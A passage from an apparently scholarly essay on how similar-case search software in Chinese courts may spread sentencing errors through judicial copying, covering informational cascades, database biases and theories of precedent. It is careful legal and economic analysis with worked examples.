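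A search that consistently favors harsher or more lenient cases is worse. Suppose the software tends to rank harsher cases first, so that the list a judge sees averages two months more than the pool. Each year's sentences then raise the average of the pool from which the next year's list is drawn. Even if that average started at the right sentence, it would end up 2 months too high at a weight of 0.5 and 18 months too high at 0.9, although reaching 18 months would take decades.

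### Copying a yes-or-no answer

Averaging makes sense for prison terms, but many legal questions have only two answers, such as whether a loan clause is valid. Economists have studied how people copy one another's choices in such situations, starting with *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for people to ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them.

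Suppose judges in different courts decide, one after another, whether the same loan clause is valid. Both answers seem equally likely at first. Each judge's own reading of the law is right 70% of the time. Each judge can also see the outcomes of earlier cases but not the reasoning behind them.

1. The first judge has nobody to copy, follows their own reading and is right 70% of the time.
2. If the second judge's reading agrees with the first outcome, the second judge gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two readings cancel out, and the judge tosses a coin. Both judges are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595. Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195. They disagree in the remaining 21% of sequences.
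3. Suppose the first two agree, but the third judge's reading points the other way. The first two are right and the third judge's reading is wrong with probability 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.1785. The reverse has probability 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.1365. The earlier answer is therefore right with a probability of 0.1785 ÷ 0.315, or 57%, and a sensible third judge copies it.
4. The fourth judge learns nothing from the third, who would have given the same answer with either reading. The fourth judge is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone afterwards.
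5. If the first two judges disagree, their answers cancel out and the third judge starts afresh, like the first.

Everyone ends up copying the wrong answer if a pair of judges agrees on it before any pair agrees on the right one. That can happen with the first pair, or with the second pair after one disagreement, and so on:

0.195 + 0.21 × 0.195 + 0.21² × 0.195 + … = 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.247

The courts therefore settle on the wrong answer in about 25% of sequences, and they settle quickly. After ten judges, the chance that nobody has started copying is 0.04%.

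A judge working alone is wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps the average judge a little, but it also stops judges' mistakes from canceling out. If eleven judges decide independently, the majority is right 92% of the time, and a higher court could learn a lot by counting their answers. If nine of the eleven copied the first two, the higher court would learn no more from the count than from the first two judgments. A judge who finds eleven matching results in a database can't easily tell whether the earlier judges decided independently or copied.

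A small change in judges' behaviour can make an error less likely to spread. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, includes a basic example in which a second judge's reading may conflict with the first judge's ruling. Suppose the second judge, and any later judge in the same position, trusts their own reading in that case instead of tossing a coin. If each reading is right 70% of the time, this lowers the share of wrong cascades to about 16%, because a second judge who disagrees now always shows it. This helps later judges, although the second judge gains nothing by it.

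The order of decisions also affects the outcome. Suppose two judges think the clause is valid and two think it is not. Every later court upholds the clause if the two who think it valid decide first, and strikes it down if the other two do, even though the evidence is the same.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on few independent readings. If someone publishes a contrary opinion, even one no more reliable than a single judge's reading, the next judge has reason to follow their own reading. An error of this kind could survive for years in a hundred judgments and then disappear after one good article or one reversal. Errors in the averaging model are harder to correct, since one new judgment barely moves an average.

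Prison sentences fit the theory of cascades less well, because a judge who is slightly more lenient than past judges can take off two months, which reveals part of what the judge thinks. According to the 2021 survey, people who can choose from a continuous range often learn the right answer eventually. But they also often choose round numbers, and a limit on the range can hide their views. If a statute sets a minimum of 36 months and most judges would have preferred 30, they all impose 36, and the next judge cannot tell that they wanted less.

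### Do courts really copy one another?

*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) applies the model to appeals courts. Each court has some private information about how the country's supreme court would interpret a law, and each sees the other appeals courts' earlier decisions. No court is bound by the others, but as decisions accumulate, each court relies more on them and less on its own information. The paper's real example is a basic provision of a US law that six federal appeals courts upheld before the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional.

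Six courts can also make the same mistake independently, so the example is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. It still illustrates why shared errors are hard to detect. Daughety and Reinganum point out that higher courts seldom review decisions on which the lower courts agree. Similarly, China's search rules require judges to report a conflict when the similar cases they find contradict one another, but not when all of them are wrong in the same way.

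Cascades are one cause of a wider pattern called path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the steps that led to it. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, finds three kinds in the common law. In the first, each decision makes the next one more likely to take the same form. In the second, the law changes in occasional bursts, but its history limits what it can change into. In the third, the order in which competing options come up affects which one wins, as with the four judges and the loan clause. Similar-case search most resembles the first kind, because every judgment that follows the list makes the next list more uniform.

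The essay *The Path Dependence of the Law* gives another reason why judges may not notice that an old rule no longer works well. Precedent spares them from justifying a decision as long as they see nothing new in the case, so they have less reason to look for changes in the world that would make the rule a poor one.

One objection to the cascade model is that real judges give reasons, while judges in the model see only outcomes. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if each person could see what earlier people knew, and not only what they did, a long enough run of contrary evidence would eventually change everyone's behaviour and the mistake would not last. A judgment that explains why a clause is valid lets the next judge check the argument. Some legal scholars therefore think that cascades between courts occur only under very special conditions.

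The objection is strong where judges write and read reasons carefully. But judges with little time may give more weight to the number of matching decisions than to the reasons given in them. In *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent*, Moukawsher, a judge in Connecticut, sees this happening in American courts and wants lawyers to explain why a rule is right instead of reporting that most judges have followed it.

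The objection is even weaker in China, where judges rarely say which similar cases influenced them, so a copied judgment reads like an independent one. A reader can check its reasons but cannot tell whether the judge believed them before seeing the search results.

Judges also hear arguments against the old rule from the side it hurts, and some of these will be strong enough to make a judge depart from any number of earlier decisions. According to the 2021 survey, a group in theory does not stay stuck on the wrong answer forever if some of its members occasionally receive private information this strong. Arguments correct errors best when lawyers know which decisions they have to attack, and Chinese lawyers usually can't see the judge's list.

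People in laboratories also copy each other less than the theory predicts. In one set of experiments, people guessed one after another, each with a private hint that was right five or six times out of nine. The theory predicts that practically every group of 40 will end in a lasting cascade, but only 8 of 116 groups did. Some people trusted their own hint when, under the theory, they should have copied, and their guesses gave those after them something new to learn from. Judges who are slightly overconfident may likewise give later judges new information.

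Using American court data, Lindquist and Cross (2005) found that judges seemed freer to follow their own ideological preferences once there were many earlier decisions. The study was testing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of judges to novelists who each write one chapter of the same book, so that every chapter leaves the next author less freedom. One likely explanation for the opposite result is that a judge with fifty precedents can find support for either side. A search engine gives judges far more cases to choose from but puts the same few at the top of the list.

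In one economic model of courts, letting some errors persist can be worthwhile. Investigating a question takes effort, and judges put in more of it when their ruling will bind later courts, because more depends on the answer. The benefit of better early rulings can outweigh the harm from the occasional mistake that lasts. This argument might apply to the Supreme People's Court when it selects a Guiding Case. It hardly applies to a county judge whose robbery judgment turns up in someone else's search, because that judge did not know that others would follow it.

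### Guiding Cases 15 and 23

The best Chinese evidence of lock-in is that later judges turned two Guiding Cases into stricter rules than the original decisions required. This evidence comes from the same study of more than 10,000 judgments that found judges rarely respond to Guiding Cases.

In Guiding Case 15, a court made three companies jointly liable for one another's debts because they had mixed their staff, business and finances. The court found the three kinds of mixing sufficient together, but some judges have since treated all three as necessary. Under that reading, a creditor loses if two companies shared their money and customers but employed different people. The original reasoning leaves such a case open, and Chinese scholars have discussed other grounds for holding the companies liable.

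Guiding Case 23 concerned a shopper who knowingly bought a defective product. The court awarded punitive damages anyway, holding that the buyer's knowledge did not matter. In passing, the court described a consumer as someone who does not buy for business or professional purposes, which goes beyond the wording of the consumer protection statute. Some courts now use that passage to reject claims by "professional counterfeit hunters", even though the original decision favoured a buyer with similarly awkward motives.

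Neither original decision was necessarily wrong. The error, if it is one, arose when judges copied the wording without the reason for it. Later decisions don't correct it. Appeal courts have reversed several decisions that openly followed a Guiding Case, but without saying whether the lower court had misapplied it. The reversal helps the party that lost in the lower court, but the next judge who searches still doesn't learn whether that court read the Guiding Case correctly.

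When Chinese judges read Guiding Cases narrowly, they keep mistakes in those cases from spreading. In Guiding Case 60, for example, a court accepted that officials could punish a company under the Food Safety Law for mislabelling food. Judges have refused to treat the same breach as grounds for a civil claim under that law, so if Guiding Case 60 were wrong, the error would stay within administrative penalties. The study gives examples of these narrow readings but does not count them, so they may be uncommon.

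### Biases already in the database

Past judgments can also contain unfair differences between groups of people or regions. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two defendants in different Chinese regions who each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan, one in a snack bar and the other in a restaurant. The first got six months and a fine of 1,000 yuan, and the second got nine months and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

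To measure such differences on a large scale, the team used 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases. For each of seven provincial-level regions, it trained a program to predict prison terms from the facts, creating a "virtual judge" that reflected the region's sentencing habits. All seven programs then predicted sentences for the same test cases. The team's inconsistency score measured how much these predictions differed, in standard deviations of the real sentences. The team then repeated the process with one program trained on male defendants and another on female defendants.

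The regions differed much more than the sexes, and the regional differences changed little over time. The regions may have differed more partly because that comparison used seven programs rather than two, and seven usually spread further apart. The scores were lowest for intentional injury (0.27) and theft (0.38) and highest for letting other people take drugs on one's premises (0.87). Minor offences generally had higher scores, but their sentences cover a narrow range, so a high score may mean a difference of a month or two.

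The method's score was above zero even when the team tested it on artificial data with no inconsistency, because the programs make errors of their own. But the score rose almost in step with the inconsistency that the team added, with correlations of at least 0.94. It is therefore a decent way to compare inconsistency between regions with inconsistency between the sexes, or inconsistency in theft cases with inconsistency in fraud cases, but it can't identify which region has the right sentences.

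The stable regional differences also don't prove lock-in, because local prices and attitudes to crime may stay much the same from year to year and the 2018 collection predates the compulsory search. *LEEC* (2023), which describes a dataset of facts and legal elements extracted from Chinese judgments, cites one study of ethnic discrimination in Chinese sentencing and another of a "penalty effect" for migrants from the countryside.

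It is less clear whether a search passes such biases on. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gender Biased Legal Case Retrieval System on Users' Decision Process* with 72 participants trained in criminal law. Each sentenced three defendants, for intentional injury, arson and embezzlement, after reading six similar cases. Everyone read the same cases, except that the sex of the defendants varied. In some lists, men received the three lightest sentences and women the three heaviest. Other lists reversed this, and the rest were more balanced.

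The biased lists had no significant effect. On average, participants whose lists favoured men gave a male embezzler 128 months, those with balanced lists gave 122, and those whose lists punished men more gave 116. This is the opposite of the order simple copying would produce, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that developers need not worry much about gender bias in search results. Each group had only 11 to 13 people, and the embezzlement sentences had a standard deviation of about 25 months, so a real effect of ten months would probably have gone undetected. The participants were also law students, not judges. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who had seen biased lists were somewhat more likely to sense a bias, but they could not say whether it concerned sex, age or region.

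There is still good reason to expect the result. A participant who copies the average of six sentences gets the same number whichever of them went to women. To pass on a bias against women, the participant would have to match the defendant with the women on the list, and people may not do that without being asked.

Suppose courts have sentenced migrants to 48 months and local people to 36 for the same conduct. A list with equal numbers of both averages 42 months, and a judge who follows that average treats both groups alike. But if the search compares whole texts, including the opening lines about the parties, a judge sentencing a migrant may see mostly migrants' cases, with an average near 48. By following that average, the judge would continue the old difference even without being prejudiced.

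The official search order similarly preserves differences between regions, because a judge's duty to search lower-court decisions ends at the provincial border. Suppose robbers have been getting 60 months in one province and 40 in the next, while judges in both would choose 36 on their own. If the judges give past cases a weight of 0.9 and search only their own province, the 20-month difference between the two pools will still be about 17 months after five years. If they searched both provinces together, they would see an average of 50 months and impose about 49. The difference in new sentences would disappear at once, but those sentences would still be about a year longer than the judges would choose on their own.

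## When consistency should yield to correction

A judge who notices that past sentences are about a year too long has to decide whether to follow them anyway. The usual argument for following them is that courts should treat like cases alike.

### Which likenesses count

In the chapter "Justice and Morality" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treated the maxim "treat like cases alike" as central to justice. But he called it "an empty form" until someone settles which similarities matter, because any two people resemble each other in some ways and differ in others. A law would be unjust if it punished red-haired murderers differently from other murderers, or if it ignored the difference between sane and insane killers.

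When a judge applies a law, the law determines which similarities between cases matter. If the criminal code makes a robber's sentence depend on the sum taken and the weapon used, the robber's height is irrelevant. But officials can apply an unjust law consistently. Hart's example is a law that bars people from public parks because of their colour, enforced only against those who broke it, after fair trials. A law can also be unjust while treating everyone alike, for instance by refusing all victims compensation for a kind of injury that deserves it. Robbery sentences that are all a year too long are unjust in the same way.

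Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argued that the maxim is superfluous as well as incomplete. Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, restates the argument with an example. Suppose a statute lets people practise law if, and only if, they pass the bar exam. Two candidates are alike for this purpose if both passed. "Treat like candidates alike" then means that people entitled to practise law are entitled to practise law, which the statute already established.

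The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky replied with examples in which the inequality seems to be the whole problem. In one, San Francisco officials refused laundry permits to every Chinese applicant and granted them to 79 of 80 white applicants. Peters answers that the officials wronged the Chinese applicants by refusing them permits for being Chinese. On that view, the refusals would have been just as wrong if no white person had applied. Burton objects in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* that Westen's test would make legal rules empty too. Few lawyers would give up rules on that ground, so a principle can be useful even when someone could restate a decision without it.

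Comparing cases can at least reveal a possible error. If two robbers did the same thing and one got 36 months and the other 60, at least one sentence needs explaining, although the comparison doesn't show which.

Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, thinks judges mostly assign likeness to cases, although the maxim "treat like cases alike" implies that they find it. Two dark blue Subarus of the same model and year are the same car for ordinary purposes, but legal cases seldom match so closely. The judge decides which differences to ignore, much as a pass/fail exam groups an excellent paper with a barely adequate one. Schauer includes Winston's 1974 article *On Treating Like Cases Alike* in a long list of works that expose the maxim's emptiness.

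Similar-case search software partly determines which cases are treated as alike, but it applies no legal test of which facts matter. A high rank is therefore not enough to support an argument from equality. The judge still has to say which shared facts matter under the law.

### Whether a past wrong gives the next person a claim

Suppose the six cases the software found for the robber really are alike in every way that matters. Each court imposed 60 months because it gave too much weight to the same detail, and judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers now all agree that 36 months was always the right sentence. Or suppose instead that the six courts imposed 24 months because they overlooked a detail, and everyone again agrees on 36.

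If the like-cases argument applies to mistakes, it implies that the next robber should get 60 months to match the others, which hardly anyone would accept. Lyons (1985), in *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent*, points out that the argument, if sound, would give judges some reason to follow every precedent, however regrettable. Lyons rejects the argument but does not deny that others might justify following precedent. Lyons also argues that reading "treat like cases alike" as a demand for moral consistency does not save the argument. One difficulty is that a judge who has changed their mind about the 60 months can be consistent by withdrawing the old opinion, without acting on it again.

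Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, argues that if a court has executed an innocent person, fairness gives it no reason to execute a second innocent person in the same position. Some defenders of the fairness argument for precedent would say that there is a reason, but that stronger reasons outweigh it. Perry replies that there is not even a weak reason, because a weak reason would tip the balance whenever the other reasons were nearly equal, and a court would then have to repeat a mistake for the sake of fairness.

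The bar exam shows why people may still feel that the second person has a complaint. Candidate X fails, but a clerk records a pass and X becomes a lawyer. Candidate Y gets the same failing score, and the clerk records it correctly. Peters considers the principle Y would need, which is that the bare fact of X's treatment is a reason to treat Y the same way. That principle isn't empty, but Peters gives several reasons to reject it:

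- Treating Y like X means treating Y unlike everyone whose exam the clerk marked correctly, so the principle contradicts itself.
- It makes the outcome depend on chance. If the clerk had processed Y first, nobody would think that Y should have passed.
- Other things can explain the feeling that something is wrong. X got an undeserved advantage, and people may lose confidence in an exam with such results.

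Peters thinks consistency matters only for its effects, such as public confidence and people's ability to plan. If departing from a mistaken past decision would do enough damage of this kind, the just decision, all things considered, may be to follow it. A judge who follows a mistaken decision for this reason has to identify the damage, because appealing to equality is not enough.

Different sentences for similar cases can both be justified. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, imagines an armed robbery for which any sentence between 8 and 12 years would be justified. One robber gets 10 years, and a second robber, alike in every relevant way, gets 12. Marmor thinks the second robber has a modest complaint, because visibly equal treatment has symbolic value and gives defendants less reason to suspect prejudice. But this gives the judge only a weak reason to choose 10, since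 published reasons and appeals can also reassure people. It gives no reason to impose a sentence outside the justified range, so it doesn't help defend the 60-month sentence.

When the old sentences were too light, the robber will argue for consistency. On Peters's view, the robber has no more right to 24 months than candidate Y has to become a lawyer. Perry considers a narrower principle, under which a court must match past treatment only when that treatment was better than its recipient deserved. He concedes that this may be sound but finds it useless for most civil disputes. If courts wrongly upheld a loan clause, the same decisions treated lenders too well and borrowers too badly, so the principle supports neither side. A criminal sentence is a little different because no opposing party loses exactly what the defendant gains, though victims and the public have an interest in it.

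The robber can also argue that he had no fair warning of a longer sentence, since 24 months was the usual term at the time of the crime. China's criminal law, like many others, applies a later statute to earlier conduct only if the later one is more lenient. That rule protects people from new statutes, but not from courts that begin to apply an unchanged statute properly. Marmor would add that a prison term is not a price, and that offenders have no claim to know it exactly in advance. I would still give the robber's argument some weight, because announcing the change first would have few drawbacks.

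If courts announced the correction and applied it only to later crimes, nobody could complain that it took them by surprise. Courts have no such reason to delay when the old sentences were too harsh. Six robbers have each received 24 months too many, a total excess of 144 months. Sentencing a seventh to 60 months would raise that total to 168 without helping the first six.

### Reasons to follow a decision one thinks mistaken

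Courts sometimes follow decisions they think are wrong. In 2016 the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that required abortion doctors to have admitting rights at a nearby hospital. In 2020 it struck down a nearly identical Louisiana law even though, as Perry notes, most of the justices by then thought the Texas decision was a mistake. Lawyers call this *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided.

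The Texas decision differs from the 60-month sentences because the judges disagreed about whether it was wrong. Most arguments for following mistaken decisions concern this situation, in which a judge believes an earlier court erred but could be mistaken.

Waldron (2012), in *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law*, insists that following precedent needs a justification because it has obvious drawbacks. Someone loses a case they should have won, and lawyers and judges spend a great deal of effort finding old decisions and arguing about what they mean. The usual justifications are predictability, equality, economy, humility and restraint on judges' power. Lawyers developed these justifications for courts whose judges know that later courts will follow their decisions. Waldron starts from Schauer's remark that today's decision is also tomorrow's precedent, and notes that people decide more cautiously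 when they worry about setting one. A county judge whose robbery judgment turns up in a similar-case search probably wasn't worried about setting a precedent.

Predictability is a reason for courts to follow past decisions, because people plan around the law and a departure can upset their plans. Marmor cautions that only legitimate expectations count, and that nobody can legitimately expect courts to treat past decisions as binding if the law says they aren't. He also doubts that exact predictability is worth much in punishment, though he accepts that people need to know their taxes in advance.

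A bank that drafted its loan contracts after reading a long run of published judgments has a fair claim to some protection, whatever the earlier judges expected. The claim is much weaker if the bank relied on a single judgment that software ranked first, and it disappears if only court staff could open the database containing that judgment. This argument for protection doesn't extend to a robber's sentence, because no robber relied on getting 60 months.

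Following an earlier decision saves a judge the work of answering the same question again, and case-search software also makes that decision easier to find. But the judge saves this work only by not re-examining the answer, which is how mistakes spread. Once everyone agrees that the old sentences were wrong, someone has already re-examined them, so following them saves no work.

Precedent can stop judges from deciding by their own preferences. Justice Potter Stewart dissented when the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives in 1965, but accepted that decision as a precedent eight years later in the abortion case *Roe v. Wade*. Schauer says such restraint is rare at that court, where most empirical studies find that precedent seldom explains the outcome. Schauer also mentions the Legal Realists, American scholars who thought that judges usually choose a result and then find a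 precedent to justify it.

A large database makes it easier to find cases that support a preferred outcome. A judge who wants a harsh sentence can probably find six harsh cases, and if the list stays in a confidential file, the parties can't object to the selection. Marmor adds that a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. The search restrains judges mainly because colleagues and superiors see the report, and they are as likely to notice a justified correction as an arbitrary departure.

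Perry combines equality and humility into a more precise argument. He gives up the idea that fairness can favour repeating a mistake, but keeps the weaker principle that if a court decided the first case *correctly*, fairness requires it to decide a like case the same way. Suppose two people commit the same offence, for which the right sentence is four months. If one gets four months and the other three, the difference is unfair, and giving both four months would remove the unfairness.

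The principle looks pointless, since a court should decide correctly anyway. It begins to matter when the court isn't sure which decision is correct. Let *p* be the probability that the earlier court was right and *q* the probability that the present court is. Let *C* be the value of deciding correctly and *F* the extra value of fairness. Departing from the earlier decision is worth *q* × *C* on average, while following it is worth *p* × (*C* + *F*), because only following can bring the bonus. The court should therefore follow if

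p × (C + F) > q × C

Perry compares this to choosing between two closed boxes, one of which contains $100. Anyone who chooses the right-hand box and finds the money there also gets a $50 bonus. If the two boxes are equally likely to hold the money, the right-hand box is worth 0.5 × $150 = $75 on average and the other is worth $50, so it makes sense to choose the right-hand one.

When the two courts are equally likely to be right, *p* equals *q* and any fairness bonus favours following the earlier decision. Otherwise, the court should follow it only if *F* ÷ *C* is greater than *q* ÷ *p* − 1. If the present court has a 60% chance of being right and the earlier one 40%, fairness has to be worth more than half as much as correctness. At 90% and 10%, it has to be worth more than eight times as much. For the 60-month sentences, *p* is close to zero, so no plausible value of fairness would justify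 a seventh such sentence.

Perry thinks a court and its predecessor are usually equally likely to be right, at least over a short period and without new evidence. He adds that even someone who gives the weak principle a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true should let it break a tie. He is right about the tie, but a very small advantage for the present court would outweigh the principle. If fairness would be worth half as much as correctness, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it justifies following the earlier decision only while the present court is at most 0.05% more likely to be right than the earlier one, in relative terms. A judge who has read the earlier judgment and found a flaw in it will often have at least that advantage, because the earlier judge never heard the criticism.

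The argument needs some adjustment for a case found by software. Perry's principle concerns one court's treatment of two people, while the search often returns other courts' decisions. Extending the principle to those decisions is easier in China, where the court system is supposed to act as a single body. The assumption of equal ability is harder to check. Perry treats more time, a larger panel and new evidence as reasons to trust the later court, but a search result seldom shows how long the earlier judge spent on the case. The argument for following a higher court's judgment is simpler, since lower courts generally know less law and will make fewer mistakes by following it.

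Six matching rulings give a judge strong reason to doubt their own contrary reading only if the courts did not copy one another. Suppose every judge's own reading is right 60% of the time, and six courts have upheld a loan clause that the present judge reads as invalid. If the six decided independently, the odds that they are right are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. If the last five copied the first, the six rulings count as only one reading, and the odds are 1 to 1.

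Waldron himself argues from the rule of law, the ideal that officials use their power within a framework of public rules, and not from these probabilities. On his account, the earlier judge must decide by a general norm and not treat the dispute as a one-off. Later judges should then take that norm seriously, because otherwise the earlier litigants will in effect have been subject to a one-off decision. Judges should also not change settled norms lightly.

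Under this argument, it matters little whether the earlier judge expected to set a precedent, because every judge has a duty to decide by general norms. But the later judge needs a norm to follow, such as a county court's statement that "a full confession shortens the sentence by a fifth." A court that only listed the facts and announced a 60-month sentence supplied no norm. A search that mainly compares sentences then gives the next judge the length of the sentence but no norm for deciding the new case.

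All of these reasons support giving past decisions some weight more strongly than they support always following them. Legal theorists call the opposite extreme, in which courts may ignore past decisions altogether, the "null model", and criticise it for sacrificing stability and equality. That criticism does not apply to a judge who reads the six judgments, explains why they were mistaken and imposes 36 months, because that judge has not ignored them.

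### One retrieved judgment under three accounts

Even when a past decision has weight, courts and scholars still debate which parts of it carry authority, as Capps (2026) notes in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*. The answer determines how far a mistake in the decision spreads.

Suppose the search returns a judgment about a man who threatened a taxi driver with a knife, took his money and later confessed. The court had to choose between an ordinary sentencing range and a heavier one starting at five years. It wrote that "robbers who use a knife belong in the heavier range" and sentenced him to five years. The judge in the current case thinks that a knife alone should not outweigh a confession. Suppose also that the judge must treat the judgment as a precedent, although Chinese law requires this only for Guiding Cases.

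The American legal philosopher Larry Alexander holds that a precedent works like a written rule. As Schauer describes this account, the exact language of the earlier case constrains later courts. The judge therefore applies the sentence about knives to every robber with a knife, as if it were in a statute. The remedy for a bad rule is for a court with the necessary power to overrule it. In *Bad Beginnings*, Alexander attacks reasoning from one case to another by similarity, partly because a wrong starting case distorts everything built on it.

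A rule from a past case is easy to apply once somebody has identified it. Barber, in *Why Precedent Works*, lists the difficulty of extracting a binding reason from a case among the obstacles to any scientific model of precedent. Guiding Cases avoid this difficulty because the Supreme People's Court writes a summary of the rule, but ordinary judgments in a database have no such summary.

Grant Lamond and John Horty see a precedent as a judgment about the balance of reasons. In Perry's summary of their account, each case contains factors that favour one side or the other, and the earlier decision shows which factors outweighed which. Here the knife outweighed the confession. The later judge must assume this was correct, but may reach a different result if the new case contains a further reason that would tip the balance. If the new robber also returned the money, for example, the judge can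 choose the ordinary range without contradicting the earlier court, which never weighed a knife against both a confession and returned money.

The third account comes from Ronald Dworkin, who compared judges to novelists writing successive chapters of one book. He asked judges to find the principles that best justify the law as a whole, both statutes and past decisions, and to decide new cases by those principles. Judges may classify past decisions that do not fit as mistakes. Such a decision still settles the dispute between its own parties but no longer influences other cases. Judges have to show that the law makes better sense without the mistaken decision, not just that it is inconvenient, and it helps if lawyers generally have come to regret it.

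The table shows what the judge may do with the same retrieved judgment under each account.

| The new case | Precedent as a rule | Precedent as a balance of reasons | Precedent as part of a coherent whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife and confession, as before | Heavier range | Heavier range | Ordinary range, if the judge can show that the old decision was a mistake |
| Knife and confession, and the robber returned the money | Heavier range | Either range | Ordinary range, on the same condition |
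| Knife and confession, but the old judgment stated no general rule | Either range | Heavier range, because the same reasons are present | Ordinary range, on the same condition |

The rule account spreads the mistake to the most cases, but everyone can see which sentence a higher court needs to overrule. Under the account based on reasons, the mistake affects fewer cases but may last longer, because judges can keep distinguishing the old decision without having to say it was wrong. Only the third account lets the judge correct the mistake in an identical case.

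The same differences appear if the earlier court was mistakenly lenient. Suppose it wrote that "robbers who confess belong in the ordinary range", and the new robber confessed but also stabbed the driver. A judge who treats that statement as a rule must choose the ordinary range, while one who weighs reasons can treat the stabbing as a new reason for a harsher sentence.

The account based on reasons also gives a test for the narrow readings of Guiding Case 24, about the pedestrian with osteoporosis. A difference between the cases must be a reason for a different result. One court declined to follow the case because a child's twig, not a car, caused the injury, but it isn't obvious why a victim hurt by a twig should have to bear the cost of having a fragile body. Limiting the case to compulsory insurance is easier to defend, because the policy of full payment may belong specifically to that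 scheme.

Peters argues that integrity, the value behind Dworkin's account, is an aspect of justice and so can't give a judge a reason to decide a case unjustly. Marmor objects that almost any two decisions can be made to fit together by adding the right principle, so a judge needs a fairly large set of past decisions before coherence favours one result over another. The six cases at the top of a search system's list are unlikely to be enough.

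Dworkin's judge would look at why earlier courts chose their sentences and whether those reasons fit the criminal code and the treatment of comparable crimes. That judge might conclude that most of the sentences were wrong. A program that calculates the usual sentence from a large database does not examine the courts' reasons in this way.

Chinese judges have more freedom than any of the three accounts allows for when the search returns something other than a Guiding Case, because under the rules they "may" refer to it but don't have to. *Precedent as Permission*, an American law review article, explores a similar arrangement, in which judges may follow a precedent but are never required to. A judge who repeats a mistaken sentence under such a rule has acted lawfully, but can't blame the earlier court, because the judge was free to decide otherwise.

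### Settled lines of cases and lists of results

Civil-law countries have traditionally given more weight to a consistent line of decisions than to any single decision. French lawyers call such a line, once settled, *jurisprudence constante*. Under Spain's civil code, case law supplements the legal order through doctrine that the Supreme Court establishes repeatedly. Courts in Louisiana, an American state with a civil code, treat one decision as merely persuasive but give considerable weight to a long line of decisions with the same reasoning. One exception is Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, whose individual decisions bind other courts.

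*Parallel Lines* (2019), which compares Argentina with the United States, concludes that the civil-law and common-law traditions differ in degree, not in kind. Common-law judges also find it easier to depart from an isolated decision than from one that courts have applied for fifty years.

Judges have good reasons to give a settled line of decisions more weight than a single one. One court may have heard poor arguments or been careless, but many courts deciding separately are less likely to go wrong in the same way. Losing parties have had several chances to attack the rule, and other people have had time to rely on it. A settled line also gives the judge the larger set of decisions that Marmor thinks coherence requires. These reasons are weaker if the later courts copied earlier decisions instead of considering the question themselves.

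The civil-law position implies that a judge should not give the top search result much weight just because it is the most similar, or treat six results that agree as a settled line of decisions. Suppose courts have decided 60 disputes about a loan clause and upheld it in 45. If the software showed each judge six of the 60 at random, about 16% of judges would see only decisions upholding the clause, although a quarter of the 60 went the other way. Ranking by similarity may produce one-sided results more often than random selection, since judgments that uphold the clause probably share wording.

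A judge who wants to know whether a line of decisions is settled needs the number of decisions on each side, their dates, the levels of the courts, and the best-reasoned decision against the majority. Dates are especially useful because totals can obscure a recent change in courts' views. If 40 decisions upheld a clause before 2022 and the ten most recent divide evenly, the total still looks one-sided. Giving preference to decisions from the past three years helps a judge notice the change, but it also hides whether the older decisions rested on reasons that still apply.

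Even a truly settled line of decisions may be wrong, as the 60-month sentences were. In most civil-law systems, such a line is strong evidence of what the code means, but the code remains the law, so a judge may depart from the line by explaining why the code requires something else. That explanation should be fuller than one for departing from a single case. It has to address the reasons in the earlier decisions and people's reliance on them, but not how many times courts repeated them.

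## How courts and databases correct past decisions

A judge who explains why a line of past sentences is wrong and imposes a shorter one corrects only that one sentence. The old judgments stay in the database, where the next judge will probably find them. To correct the mistake for everyone, a court has to reject the old decisions openly, and people who search the database have to learn that it did.

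### Distinguishing and avoiding a bad case

Distinguishing is the easiest way to avoid following an earlier decision, because any judge can do it without asking a superior or calling the earlier court wrong. It also does the least to correct the mistake, since the old case keeps its authority wherever the facts match. Software that compares texts will rank the old case as highly as before, and may list the new judgment as another match because it discusses the same facts.

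Counting how often judges distinguish a case could help identify flawed rules. If 35 of the 40 judges who considered a case found a reason not to follow it, its rule is probably wrong or too broad. Chinese courts can't easily make this count because their judges rarely mention the similar cases they considered.

*论背离指导性案例及其限制* ("On Departures from Guiding Cases and Their Limits"; Lu Xingfu, 2022) examines judges who should have followed a Guiding Case and did not. Instead of properly distinguishing the case, some cite the public interest or give the case a strained reading, and others just state that China is not a case-law country. Lu wants precise conditions for the public-interest exception. Lu also wants parties to be able to appeal a first- or second-instance judgment directly to the Supreme People's Court when they think a judge has wrongly departed from a Guiding Case.

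Lu aims to make judges comply with Guiding Cases, but such appeals could also help correct a bad one. At present, a judge who thinks a Guiding Case is mistaken has good reason to cite a small difference in the facts instead of disagreeing openly, so the Supreme People's Court never hears the argument. If these disputes regularly reached the Court, it would have to defend the Guiding Case or withdraw it.

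### Appeals to judges who run the same search

An appeal court corrects a judgment only if somebody appeals and the judges notice the mistake. Mistakes are harder to notice when both courts search the same database. If a trial judge followed six harsh judgments, an appeal judge who runs the same search will find the same six, and the sentence will look normal.

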